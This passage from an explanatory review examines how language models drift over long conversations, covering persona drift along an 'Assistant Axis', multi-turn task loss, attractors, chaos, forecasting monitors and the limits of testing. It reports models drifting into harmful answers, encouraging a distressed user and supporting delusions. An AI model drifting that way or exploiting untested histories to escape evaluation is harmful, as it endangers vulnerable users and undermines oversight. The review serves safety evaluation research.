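and $a = m$, so the "equilibrium" is just the average. In this case the line also explains half of the variance in the changes. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders, the slopes were −0.96 and −1.05, and the line explained 49% of the variance both times. That is almost exactly what independent noise would produce.

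Each line also seems to rest on only seven points. Eight turns give seven changes, and each of the six rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report is a value that seven points can produce. The small sample might explain the slope of −2.44 for Llama 8B with reminders, which implies an unstable system. Each turn would multiply the distance from $D^*$ by $1+b$, here −1.44, so the model would overshoot the equilibrium by more each time. Dongre and colleagues also describe reminders as consistently lowering the equilibrium, but for Llama 70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

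Their theory has a related gap. They derive an upper bound on how far the divergence can be from $D^*$ after $t$ turns, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the starting distance, which shrinks by a constant factor every turn. The second is constant and proportional to the largest possible noise minus the average strength of the reminders. If the average reminder is stronger than the largest possible noise, the second term is negative, and the whole bound eventually becomes negative too, which is impossible for a distance. They present the bound as an aid to interpretation, and the simpler linear model, in which a reminder of any strength lowers the equilibrium, doesn't need it.

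Using a model as the reference creates a further problem. GPT-4.1 should have no divergence from itself, yet Dongre and colleagues give its self-divergence as below 0.05 in one place, and its equilibrium as about 0.7 in another and 1.8 in a third. More importantly, GPT-4.1 reads the same growing conversation as the model it is scoring. If both get worse at the same rate, $D_t$ stays flat. A flat line therefore shows that the test model isn't moving away from GPT-4.1, but its behaviour may still be changing.

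### Moving away from the assistant persona

Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a reference inside the model to study how firmly three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, stay in that role.

Lu and colleagues first had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts per character, giving 1,200 answers for each. Another AI model judged whether each answer was in character, and they dropped the ones that weren't. For the rest, they averaged the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, to get one vector per character. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour. They then subtracted the average of the fully in-character vectors from the ordinary one to get a direction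 they call the Assistant Axis. Characters like the consultant and the reviewer lie near the assistant's end, while those like the ghost and the bard lie far from it.

They then checked that the direction affects behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. Pushing the activations towards the assistant's end made models less likely to comply with prompts that assign them a harmful persona. Pushing the other way made them more likely to claim to be someone else. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but after a push away from the assistant's end it said it was born in São Paulo.

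Lu and colleagues tested three models by having three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the assistant's normal range when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

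Another result from Lu and colleagues suggests that much of this apparent drift may be a response to the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. A therapy conversation might therefore show a steady slide because the user's messages become steadily more emotional. If so, the same late message might move a model with no earlier conversation almost as far. They don't test this directly, and they point out that the latest message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

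The movement can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to act as a broker of insider information and began far from the assistant's end. After the user asked several ordinary questions about trading, it returned to the normal range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused to explain how to get a fake passport, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

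Lu and colleagues gave models a character in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further a model was from the assistant after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

To stabilise the models, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the vector of activations, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ a threshold, the method replaces $h$ with

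$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along the axis. If $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 10, capping raises a position of 4 to 10 and leaves a position of 12 unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied capping to a band of middle-to-late layers in Qwen and Llama. Harmful answers to prompts that assigned a persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

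The 60% figure is weak evidence about long conversations, because it comes from single-request prompts. Lu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same kind of prompts, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. For longer conversations, the evidence is a few case studies in which they replayed the same user messages with capping switched on. In one, the original Llama had encouraged a user who talked about leaving the world behind, while the capped version recognised the signs of distress. In another, the original Qwen had supported a user's delusions about AI consciousness, while the capped version hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. A real user would probably have replied differently to the better answers, so the replays can't show how the conversations would have gone.

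### Losing track of a task given in pieces

A model can also do worse on a task because the task arrives over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took 600 tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into small pieces. For example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later turns reveal, one at a time, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. An AI model played the user. The baseline was the same model's score when it got the whole task at once.

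Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by 39% on average when the models received tasks in pieces over several turns. Every model did worse on every task. To check that rewording the tasks wasn't the cause, Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the pieces at once as a list, and the models kept 95% of their original performance.

The researchers repeated each conversation ten times to separate two kinds of loss. Aptitude was a model's 90th-percentile score on a task, and unreliability was the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a model's good and bad runs on the same task an average of 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. Models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and kept relying on those guesses after the user supplied the real details. Setting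 the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points, so small differences early on can lead to very different results.

The loss comes suddenly rather than gradually. In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and their reliability stayed about as low when the tasks were split further.

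Restating the task helped here, as it did in τ-bench, but only partly. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the full task at once and 59.1 when given it in pieces. A final message repeating all the pieces raised that score to 76.6, recovering about half the loss, with the earlier wrong answers still in the context. Repeating all the pieces so far at each turn is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last, but it raised the score only from 59.1 to 65.3.

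These results also weaken the case that drift is bounded. Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their reference model, but it was one of the 15 models and kept only about 62% of its performance when the task came in pieces. It may have held up better as a reference, because they used different tasks and gave it the original goal, but it isn't a fixed standard of good behaviour in every conversation.

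Newer models have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the six tasks, with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2's reported average fell from 92.7 to 48.5, although its four separate scores for the full tasks average 91.1, not 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

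Liu and colleagues argue that models lose track of what the user wants but can still do the task. They gave a second model, the mediator, the conversation and a short list of rules drawn from earlier failures, and it rewrote the conversation as one complete request. GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6 when it received only this request. A tool that stored facts from the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting facts doesn't seem to be the main problem.

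They also claim that the user's words leave out information that no amount of training could recover. This is less convincing for these tests, because the user has revealed everything by the last turn. The mediator's success shows that much of the missing performance was recoverable from the transcript. A model that fails at the end of a conversation may therefore still have the ability it seems to have lost, which matters to testers if the ability is dangerous.

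It is hard to know how closely these tests match real use. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user never corrects the model's wrong assumptions, as many real users would. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations may be harder, because their simulated user always stays on topic and eventually supplies enough information.

### What developers report about longer conversations

None of these experiments went far beyond 15 turns. Developers can observe much longer conversations, but they publish much less detail. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI thought that parts of the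 model's safety training might degrade as the conversation grew, but gave no figures for how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The post's text doesn't give the number of turns that counted as long. OpenAI also reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer than the version it was compared with and held up better over long conversations about self-harm. The related addendum to the GPT-5 system card, which describes OpenAI's safety tests, compares the October update with the default model of 15 August.

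*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reports that a further update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting values, but the share of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so for suicide and self-harm it was at most two-thirds before the update if the 50% is a relative gain, and at most half if it means percentage points. The earlier model therefore failed at least a third of the time on these deliberately difficult cases. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 95%, since the two tests used different conversations, but it shows how much the result depends on which long conversations a developer chooses.

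The update also lets ChatGPT keep short safety notes between conversations, so that it can recognise a risk that appears only across several conversations. Stored memory can also cause drift, which the section on saved states covers.

There is less public evidence about agents that work alone through many steps. OpenAI, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI published no figures for either effect, so it is unclear how quickly the models forget instructions or how much of the problem remains after this training.

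### Steady decay or a bounded equilibrium

On the steady-decay view, each turn moves the model a little further from its starting behaviour, and nothing brings it back. On the equilibrium view, behaviour moves at first and then fluctuates around a stable level. The studies supporting the two views use conversations of different lengths and measure drift against different reference points.

| Source | Length | Reference | Result |
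|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | 8 turns in the rewriting task | GPT-4.1 reading the same conversation | No steady growth |
| Laban and Hayashi | 2 to 8 pieces | The same task in one message | Large loss by the second turn, then little change |
| Lu and colleagues | Up to 15 turns | The model's default assistant persona | Large shift in therapy and philosophy, small in coding and writing |
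| OpenAI, August 2025 | "Long", with no number given | Intended safe behaviour | Safeguards sometimes weaken |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Long agent runs, with no number given | The instructions given | Instructions remembered less well |

The best numerical evidence favours a plateau, but it covers only short conversations. The evidence for decay covers longer ones, but it comes mostly from a developer's general statements. Both results can occur even at the same length. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study that found significant drift in the persona of Llama 2 70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself. According to Lu and colleagues, that study proposed that drift occurs because the model pays less attention to its opening instructions as the conversation grows. If so, some decay is likely for as long as the conversation keeps growing, unless someone repeats the instructions. Models that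 talk to each other can also settle into characteristic patterns, which the next section covers.

A plateau isn't necessarily safe, since the stable level may be bad. An average can also be stable while a few conversations go badly wrong. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Failures in that group would barely affect an average over ordinary conversations.

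Short tests also can't easily distinguish a slow approach to equilibrium from steady decay. Suppose one model's divergence starts at 0 and grows by 0.2 every turn, while another's starts the same way but has a weak restoring force, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = -0.02$, so it eventually settles at 10. After eight turns, their divergences are 1.6 and about 1.5. After 100 turns, they are 20 and about 8.7. The random variation in Llama 70B's divergence had a standard deviation of about 4.3. With that much noise in each reading, the gap between the two curves would be smaller than the noise until about turn 55. A tester could separate them within eight turns only by averaging thousands of conversations, and would still have to assume that the same rule holds for the next 500 turns.

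## Long-run behaviour: attractors, sensitivity and forecasting

A tester can run a model for 500 turns to see how it behaves by then, but each user's history is different, so one long run covers only one history. Predicting the model's later behaviour from earlier measurements would take much less computation. How well this can work depends on two properties that researchers have borrowed from dynamical systems theory, the study of systems whose next state follows from their present one.

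### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a region that many histories end up in and tend to stay in. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin. Suppose a stored number moves halfway towards 1 at each step if it is positive, and halfway towards −1 if it is negative. Starting from 0.2, it goes to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and on towards 1, while from −0.2 it approaches −1. The rule has two attractors, 1 and −1, whose basins are the positive and the negative numbers respectively. A tester who tries only positive starting values will never see the number approach −1, however many runs they do.

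An attractor can also be a cycle. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study in which models that repeatedly paraphrased a text settled into alternating between two forms of it.

### Sensitive dependence

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of how language models reason towards an answer, treats this as a defining feature of chaos. If $\delta_0$ is the initial difference, then after $t$ steps it is roughly

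$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system.

For example, take a number between 0 and 1 and delete its first decimal digit at every step, so that 0.123456 becomes 0.23456. After five steps, 0.123456 has become 0.6 and 0.123457 has become 0.7, so a difference of one millionth has grown to one tenth. Each extra digit that a tester measures at the start allows only one more step of prediction. The long-run statistics are still easy to predict. The number stays between 0 and 1, and from almost every starting number it spends half its time below 0.5.

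A system can have either property without the other:

| System | Several attractors | Sensitive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Move halfway towards 1 or −1, depending on the sign | Yes | No |
| Delete the first decimal digit | No | Yes |
| Move halfway towards a fixed value | No | No |
| Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit | Yes | Yes |

Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same point with Hopfield networks, which store each memory as a separate attractor, and Lorenz's equations, a standard example of chaos with a single attractor.

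Chaos and sensitivity near a basin boundary are easy to confuse in an experiment. Under the first rule in the table, 0.001 and −0.001 end up far apart because they lie on either side of a basin boundary. Two starting points on the same side get closer together, whereas in a chaotic system small differences grow almost everywhere.

### Where models end up when they talk to each other

The best-known possible attractor in a language model appeared in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, over 90% of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied with a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

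Ko and Geiping tested whether other models have characteristic endpoints too. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one agent assigned to support a position and the other to oppose it. The two agents were copies of one model in self-play and different models in mixed-play. The study used seven models, plus Claude Opus 4.5 in shorter self-play runs. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar texts, and subtracted the topic's average embedding.

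In self-play, the conversations started in a shared region and moved apart into regions typical of each model, whether or not the agents had assigned sides. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the conversations ended in similar places.

They measured how distinct the regions were with a basin separation score. Let $W_A$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s final replies from their centre $\mu_A$, and let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between $A$'s final replies and $B$'s. The score is

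$$S_A = \min_{B \neq A} \frac{d^2(A,B)}{W_A}$$

All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as evidence of separation. But the definitions imply that

$$\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

so the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. Even Gemini Flash's 4.08 consists of the automatic 1, about 2 from the wider spread of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, and only about 1.1 from the distance between their centres.

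Ko and Geiping's silhouette analysis is better evidence. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066 and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. Shuffling the labels showed that grouping by model was better than chance, but 0.066 is weak clustering. The spread of replies across topics grew between the first and last turn for five of the eight models, but we would expect it to shrink if conversations were converging on a small region. They call the regions "attractor-like" and broad, which seems fair. Twenty turns are too few to show whether a conversation would stay in one.

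In mixed-play, models usually moved towards their partners. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and $m$ the endpoint of $A$ when it debates $B$. The pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

If $A$ ends at 0 and $B$ at 10 in self-play, and $A$ ends at 3 when paired with $B$, then $\alpha$ is 0.3. The average $\alpha$ was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.27, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.67. Haiku moved each of its five partners more than they moved it, though the difference with Qwen 3.5 could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so other partners may not move it as much.

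Chance alone can also make $\alpha$ positive. If $A$'s self-play endpoint is, by chance, unusually far from $B$'s, $A$'s next endpoint will probably be closer to $B$'s even if $B$ has no influence. But the models' writing also changed. Another AI model scored the replies for meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). Haiku scored 0.33 in self-play, and the next-highest model scored 0.12. Partners' scores rose by about 0.15 on average when they debated Haiku. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku questioned whether the two sides had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite then took up the same theme.

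### What embeddings can and cannot show

Embeddings, which represent text as numbers, let a tester compare thousands of replies to find where conversations go without deciding in advance what to look for. Ko and Geiping found the same broad pattern with a second embedding model, so the regions aren't specific to the first one.

However, a small distance between embeddings doesn't mean that two replies are equally safe. Two answers about paracetamol that differ only in the dose would probably have very similar embeddings, while adding several sentences of thanks to a harmless answer could change its embedding a lot. Ko and Geiping found a milder example in their data, where Grok 4.1's replies became similar in embedding space while its supporters and opposers still held different positions. Their other measures cover style and opinion, so the study doesn't show whether a model in one region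 refuses harmful requests less often than a model in another. A tester could use embeddings to notice that a conversation has reached an unfamiliar region, but would then have to test the model's behaviour there.

### Small differences that grow

The most direct evidence of sensitive dependence comes from committees of models. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had five agents discuss a policy choice for 20 rounds. They ran the models on their own hardware and removed all randomness, so repeating a run gave exactly the same result. They gave the committee 20 versions of each of 12 benchmark scenarios, differing only in wording or formatting. The committee's preferences moved apart between versions over the rounds, and the final decision often changed.

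When the agents judged the scenario once, without discussion, rewording still changed some decisions, though usually fewer, so deliberation didn't cause all of the difference. In separate tests on commercial models, keeping fewer past arguments in memory reduced the divergence in all four scenarios tried.

The measured growth is slow. Shimao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average distance between runs from round 3 to round 20. For commercial models given identical prompts on a health policy question, the slopes ranged from 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the committee's design. At these rates, differences grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 5 over the 17 rounds. Exponential growth is hard to distinguish from steady growth over such a small range. Committees settling on different options would also move apart, so the result could reflect several attractors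 instead of chaos. Shimao and colleagues say they have not proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

A follow-up by two of the same researchers, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), suggests how small differences enter a deliberation. They altered the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model that always picked the most likely next token. The changes ranged from a thousandth of the activations' size to their full size, and some control trials had no change. Where the top two tokens were nearly tied, the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials, but more than half of these came from the largest changes. With changes of at most a tenth of the activations' size, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials. Where the top token had a clear lead, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials, even with the largest changes. So a small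 change often has no effect, but occasionally it alters a token, and every later agent then reads a different text.

They let the committee continue after 15 of these altered replies. The text stayed different in all 15, but only four led to a change in a preference or decision, and three changed the final decision. These were selected cases, so the proportions don't estimate how often this would happen in use. The cases show that text can diverge without changing the committee's decision.

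### The argument from chaos and multiple attractors

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that both properties could be fundamental obstacles to testing models that keep learning. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Forecasting from test runs assumes that similar states and inputs lead to similar behaviour.
2. Chaos would break this assumption, and models that keep learning could plausibly be chaotic, because their updates are nonlinear functions of very many variables.
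3. Sampling assumes that test runs reveal the full range of behaviour a model may develop.
4. Several attractors would break this assumption, because runs within one basin reveal nothing about the others. Models could plausibly have several, since stored memories can reinforce themselves and long contexts can lock a pattern in.
5. A single example can demonstrate either obstacle, but ruling one out requires a guarantee about every possible state.

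If this is right, a model could behave well in every test run and still become harmful after a rare history. Randomness in the model doesn't remove the problem, because random systems can also amplify small differences.

The assumption about similar states is stronger than some forecasts need. A tester usually wants to predict a behavioural profile, and the digit-deleting rule shows that summaries of this kind can be predictable when individual paths aren't. A tester might be able to forecast that a model will give bad advice in 1% of conversations without knowing which ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that a tester can't infer a system's behaviour at a particular earlier time from the fact that its long-run statistics don't depend on where it started.

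The comparison with weather also has a limit. Weather forecasts fail partly because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, whereas a developer can copy a model's state exactly. If the developer also knew the next 100 inputs and any random choices, they could run the copy to find out what the model would do. The remaining uncertainty is about the inputs, and sensitive dependence still matters because a user's real messages will differ at least slightly from the predicted ones.

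Nonlinearity isn't enough to make chaos likely. The rule with attractors at 1 and −1, for example, is nonlinear but not chaotic. The evidence for bounded drift from Dongre and colleagues counts against unlimited growth but not against chaos, since the digit-deleting rule is chaotic and always stays between 0 and 1. It would be better evidence against chaos if copies with slightly different states became more alike when given the same inputs.

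How likely sampled tests are to miss a basin depends on how the tester chooses the histories. Every copy of a release starts in the same state, so later inputs lead copies into different basins. If test histories have the same mix of inputs as real use, and last as long, they will lead copies into each basin about as often as real use does, and will probably miss only the rare ones. Missing a rare basin still matters if it is very harmful or if attackers look for it deliberately.

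The evidence for several attractors within one model is also thin. The regions that Ko and Geiping found belong to different models, and debates by the same model usually ended in the same broad region. However, they cite a study in which DeepSeek-V3's conversations formed distinct clusters, and the cluster could be predicted from the input conversation. Several attractors of this kind would make sampling harder but forecasting easier, since recognising the basin early would be enough to predict roughly where the conversation ends up.

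The claim that examples are easy to find and guarantees are hard to give is true of most safety testing. Sampling cannot prove that no prompt will make a frozen model respond harmfully. Examples are less conclusive than Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest. Two runs may diverge because they start on opposite sides of a basin boundary or because small differences between them grow temporarily, so one diverging pair doesn't establish chaos.

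Guarantees are possible for some update rules. If two copies of the halfway memory receive the same inputs, the difference between them halves at every step, whatever their states, so the memory isn't chaotic. No proof this simple is available for a large language model, which is one reason Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose update rules that testers can analyse.

### Forecasting monitors

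Pacchiardi and colleagues propose training a monitor, a separate model that predicts how a model's behaviour will change with use. Each training example would come from a long test run and contain the model's state at some point, the inputs it then received, and its measured behaviour afterwards. The monitor would learn to predict that behaviour from the state and inputs, without needing to predict the full internal state.

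Forecasting one step ahead is easiest, because over longer periods the monitor must also allow for how the model's answers will influence the user's next messages. Training data are also hard to collect, because every example needs a fresh measurement of the model's behaviour.

A monitor's probabilities should be calibrated. If it gives each of 100 copies a 20% chance of starting to comply with harmful requests within a month, about 20 of them should do so. A useful monitor also has to give higher probabilities to the copies that later go wrong. If one copy in 1,000 goes wrong, a monitor that gives every copy a 0.1% chance is calibrated but can't identify the bad one. The monitor should also report when a history is unlike anything in its training data, since its calibration may not hold there.

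Some forecasts may only narrow the range of outcomes. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each agent in a group as having a hidden anchor belief and reports that discussions settle within the range these anchors span. A tester who can estimate the anchors before a discussion ends could use them to forecast the range in which it will settle.

### Predicting behaviour from accumulated context

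Pacchiardi and colleagues give one worked example of forecasting. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes how Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues put up to 128 example exchanges in a model's context, which was Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments. In these exchanges, the assistant answered as a particular character would. The five main characters included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. In most of the experiments, the model had to say whether it would make a given statement.

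They treat each example as evidence that the model should take on the character. With $N$ examples, the log odds of answering in character are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial tendency, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The last term represents activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards the character. The steering has strength $m$ and effect $a$.

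Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering. The probability of answering in character is 0.25% with no examples, 5% after 9, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. The change is fairly abrupt, but setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point in advance, $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)} = 36$. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the crossover comes after 16 examples.

On held-out data, the correlation between the fitted formula's predictions and the model's actual behaviour was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can be predictable.

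The result is weaker evidence that a monitor could forecast a long history from a short one. Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on held-out steering strengths, so the fitting data could still include long contexts at other strengths. Every example in a context supported the same character, whereas a real user's messages would be more mixed. The formula uses only the number of examples and the steering strength, so it ignores the order of the examples. They fitted it to average behaviour, and a single conversation could differ considerably from that. The results come mainly from three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and steering had no clear effect on some others, such as phi-4-mini.

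A more demanding test would fit the formula to contexts of up to 16 examples and predict the answers after 128. In the example above, the probability would be only 12% at 16 examples, so a small error in estimating $\alpha$ could move the predicted crossover a long way. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would move the crossover from 36 examples to about 88.

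## Why no test can cover every history

Forecasting matters partly because there are far too many histories for a tester to try in advance. Suppose a user sends fifty messages in a conversation, and each is one of only ten kinds, such as a question, a correction or a complaint. There are then $10^{50}$ possible histories. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about $3 \times 10^{33}$ years, while the universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old.

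The real number is higher because the model's own answers are part of the history, and they vary by chance. Sorting messages into ten kinds also assumes that all messages of one kind have the same effect, but the committees of models in the previous section sometimes changed their decision when only the wording of the scenario changed.

A developer could avoid having to cover every possible history by testing each copy of the model in the state it has actually reached. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every update ideal but infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user. If each conversation turn updated the model, a 1,000-question test would require 1,000 extra answers per turn.

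### Many histories, fewer states

The number of histories overstates the problem if many of them leave the model in the same state. How many states remain depends on the update rule:

| What the model keeps from fifty messages of ten kinds | Largest possible number of states |
|---|---|
| The highest value so far, if the kinds are the values 1 to 10 | 10 |
| The last two messages | 100 |
| How often each kind occurred, without the order | About 12.6 billion |
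| The whole conversation | $10^{50}$ |

In automata theory, the study of abstract machines that move between states, two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation would produce the same outputs after either one. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest machine with a given behaviour has one state for each group of equivalent histories. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) connects this theorem with the 1950s procedure for merging a machine's equivalent states.

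For a language model, "the same outputs" has to mean the same output probabilities. By that standard, hardly any two conversations are equivalent, because a small difference in the context usually shifts the probabilities slightly. A tester would therefore ignore small differences in these probabilities. If the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and changes in it smaller than 0.001 have no noticeable effect, about a thousand evenly spaced values cover every history.

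### What experiments on a closed machine can show

In a black-box test, the tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but can't look inside. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore showed that for any machine with a finite number of states, and any finite experiment of this kind, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. If the longest test had fifty inputs, for example, the other machine could copy the original for fifty inputs while counting them, and then do something else.

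Moore also described a machine whose states all behave differently, although no single experiment can determine which one it started in. Each input changes the state, so an input that distinguishes two of the possible starting states may turn two others into the same state. Testers of AI models can often avoid this problem by copying the state and giving each copy a different input.

The machine that counts to fifty needs extra states to do its counting. If the tester knows that a machine has few states, it can't hide a difference for that long. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turned this into a practical method. It compares a known machine that has $n$ states with an unknown one that has at most $m$:

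1. Estimate $m$. Chow leaves this to human judgement.
2. Write a set of input sequences, $P$, that reaches every state of the known machine and then tries every input from there.
3. Write a second set, $W$, that produces different outputs from any two states of the known machine.
4. After each sequence in $P$, send every possible string of up to $m-n$ inputs, followed by each sequence in $W$. The extra strings are there to find states that the known machine lacks.
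5. Compare the outputs of the two machines.

If all the outputs match and the unknown machine has no more than $m$ states, the two machines are equivalent. This is a proof, even though the tester has tried only finitely many of the infinitely many possible histories. The theorem assumes that the current state and input fully determine the next output and next state. Chow used the method to check software designs, treating the design as the known machine and the correct version, described only informally, as the unknown one. The theorem also applies when the unknown machine is a finished product whose internal workings the tester can't inspect.

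The cost grows very quickly with $m$. With $k$ possible inputs, $P$ has about $nk$ sequences and there are $k^{m-n}$ strings of the greatest length, so the number of tests grows roughly as

$$n \cdot |W| \cdot k^{\,m-n+1}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of sequences in $W$. In one of Chow's examples, a command language for computer graphics with 7 states and 18 inputs, about 400 test sequences were enough, and they exposed eight errors. This assumed that the correct version had no extra states. Allowing for one would have required about 7,600 sequences, and allowing for five would have required about 800 million.

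### No useful bound for a learned memory

Any computer memory has a finite number of possible contents, so $m$ always exists in principle. In the 760-million-parameter model of Tandon and colleagues, about 88 million weights change during use. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about $10^{26,000,000}$ possible states, and the number of tests in Chow's method grows exponentially with $m$. Fifty turns alone could reach up to about $10^{50}$ states. Chow similarly warned that a finite-state machine isn't an adequate model of ordinary software whose behaviour depends on a variable with a large range.

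A tester of an AI model also has no known machine to compare it with, because nobody has a complete diagram of how a helpful assistant should respond to every input in every state.

Ignoring small differences between states helps less when each state contains many numbers. A grid with ten values for each of 100 numbers has $10^{100}$ points. Coverage might still be possible if only a few combinations of the numbers affected behaviour. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is one such combination and is related to how often models give harmful answers. But covering that axis wouldn't be enough unless the tester could show that nothing else in the state affected the answers.

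### What a series of clean runs shows

Statistical testing gives up on covering every history and estimates how often histories go wrong. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all histories, weighted by how often they occur in use, leads to a harmful state. If a tester draws $N$ histories independently from that use and can recognise a harmful state, the probability that none of them is harmful is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

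$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If 20 tested histories all come out clean, the upper limit on the rate of harmful histories is 13.9% at 95% confidence, or about one in seven. If the true rate were higher, a series of 20 tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The limit falls to about 1% after 300 clean histories and 0.1% after 3,000.

The number of possible histories doesn't appear in the formula, so three thousand clean histories give the same limit whether there are $10^{50}$ possibilities or $10^{500}$, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country. The count at the start of this section is therefore a good argument that testing can't give certainty, but it doesn't prevent us from making estimates.

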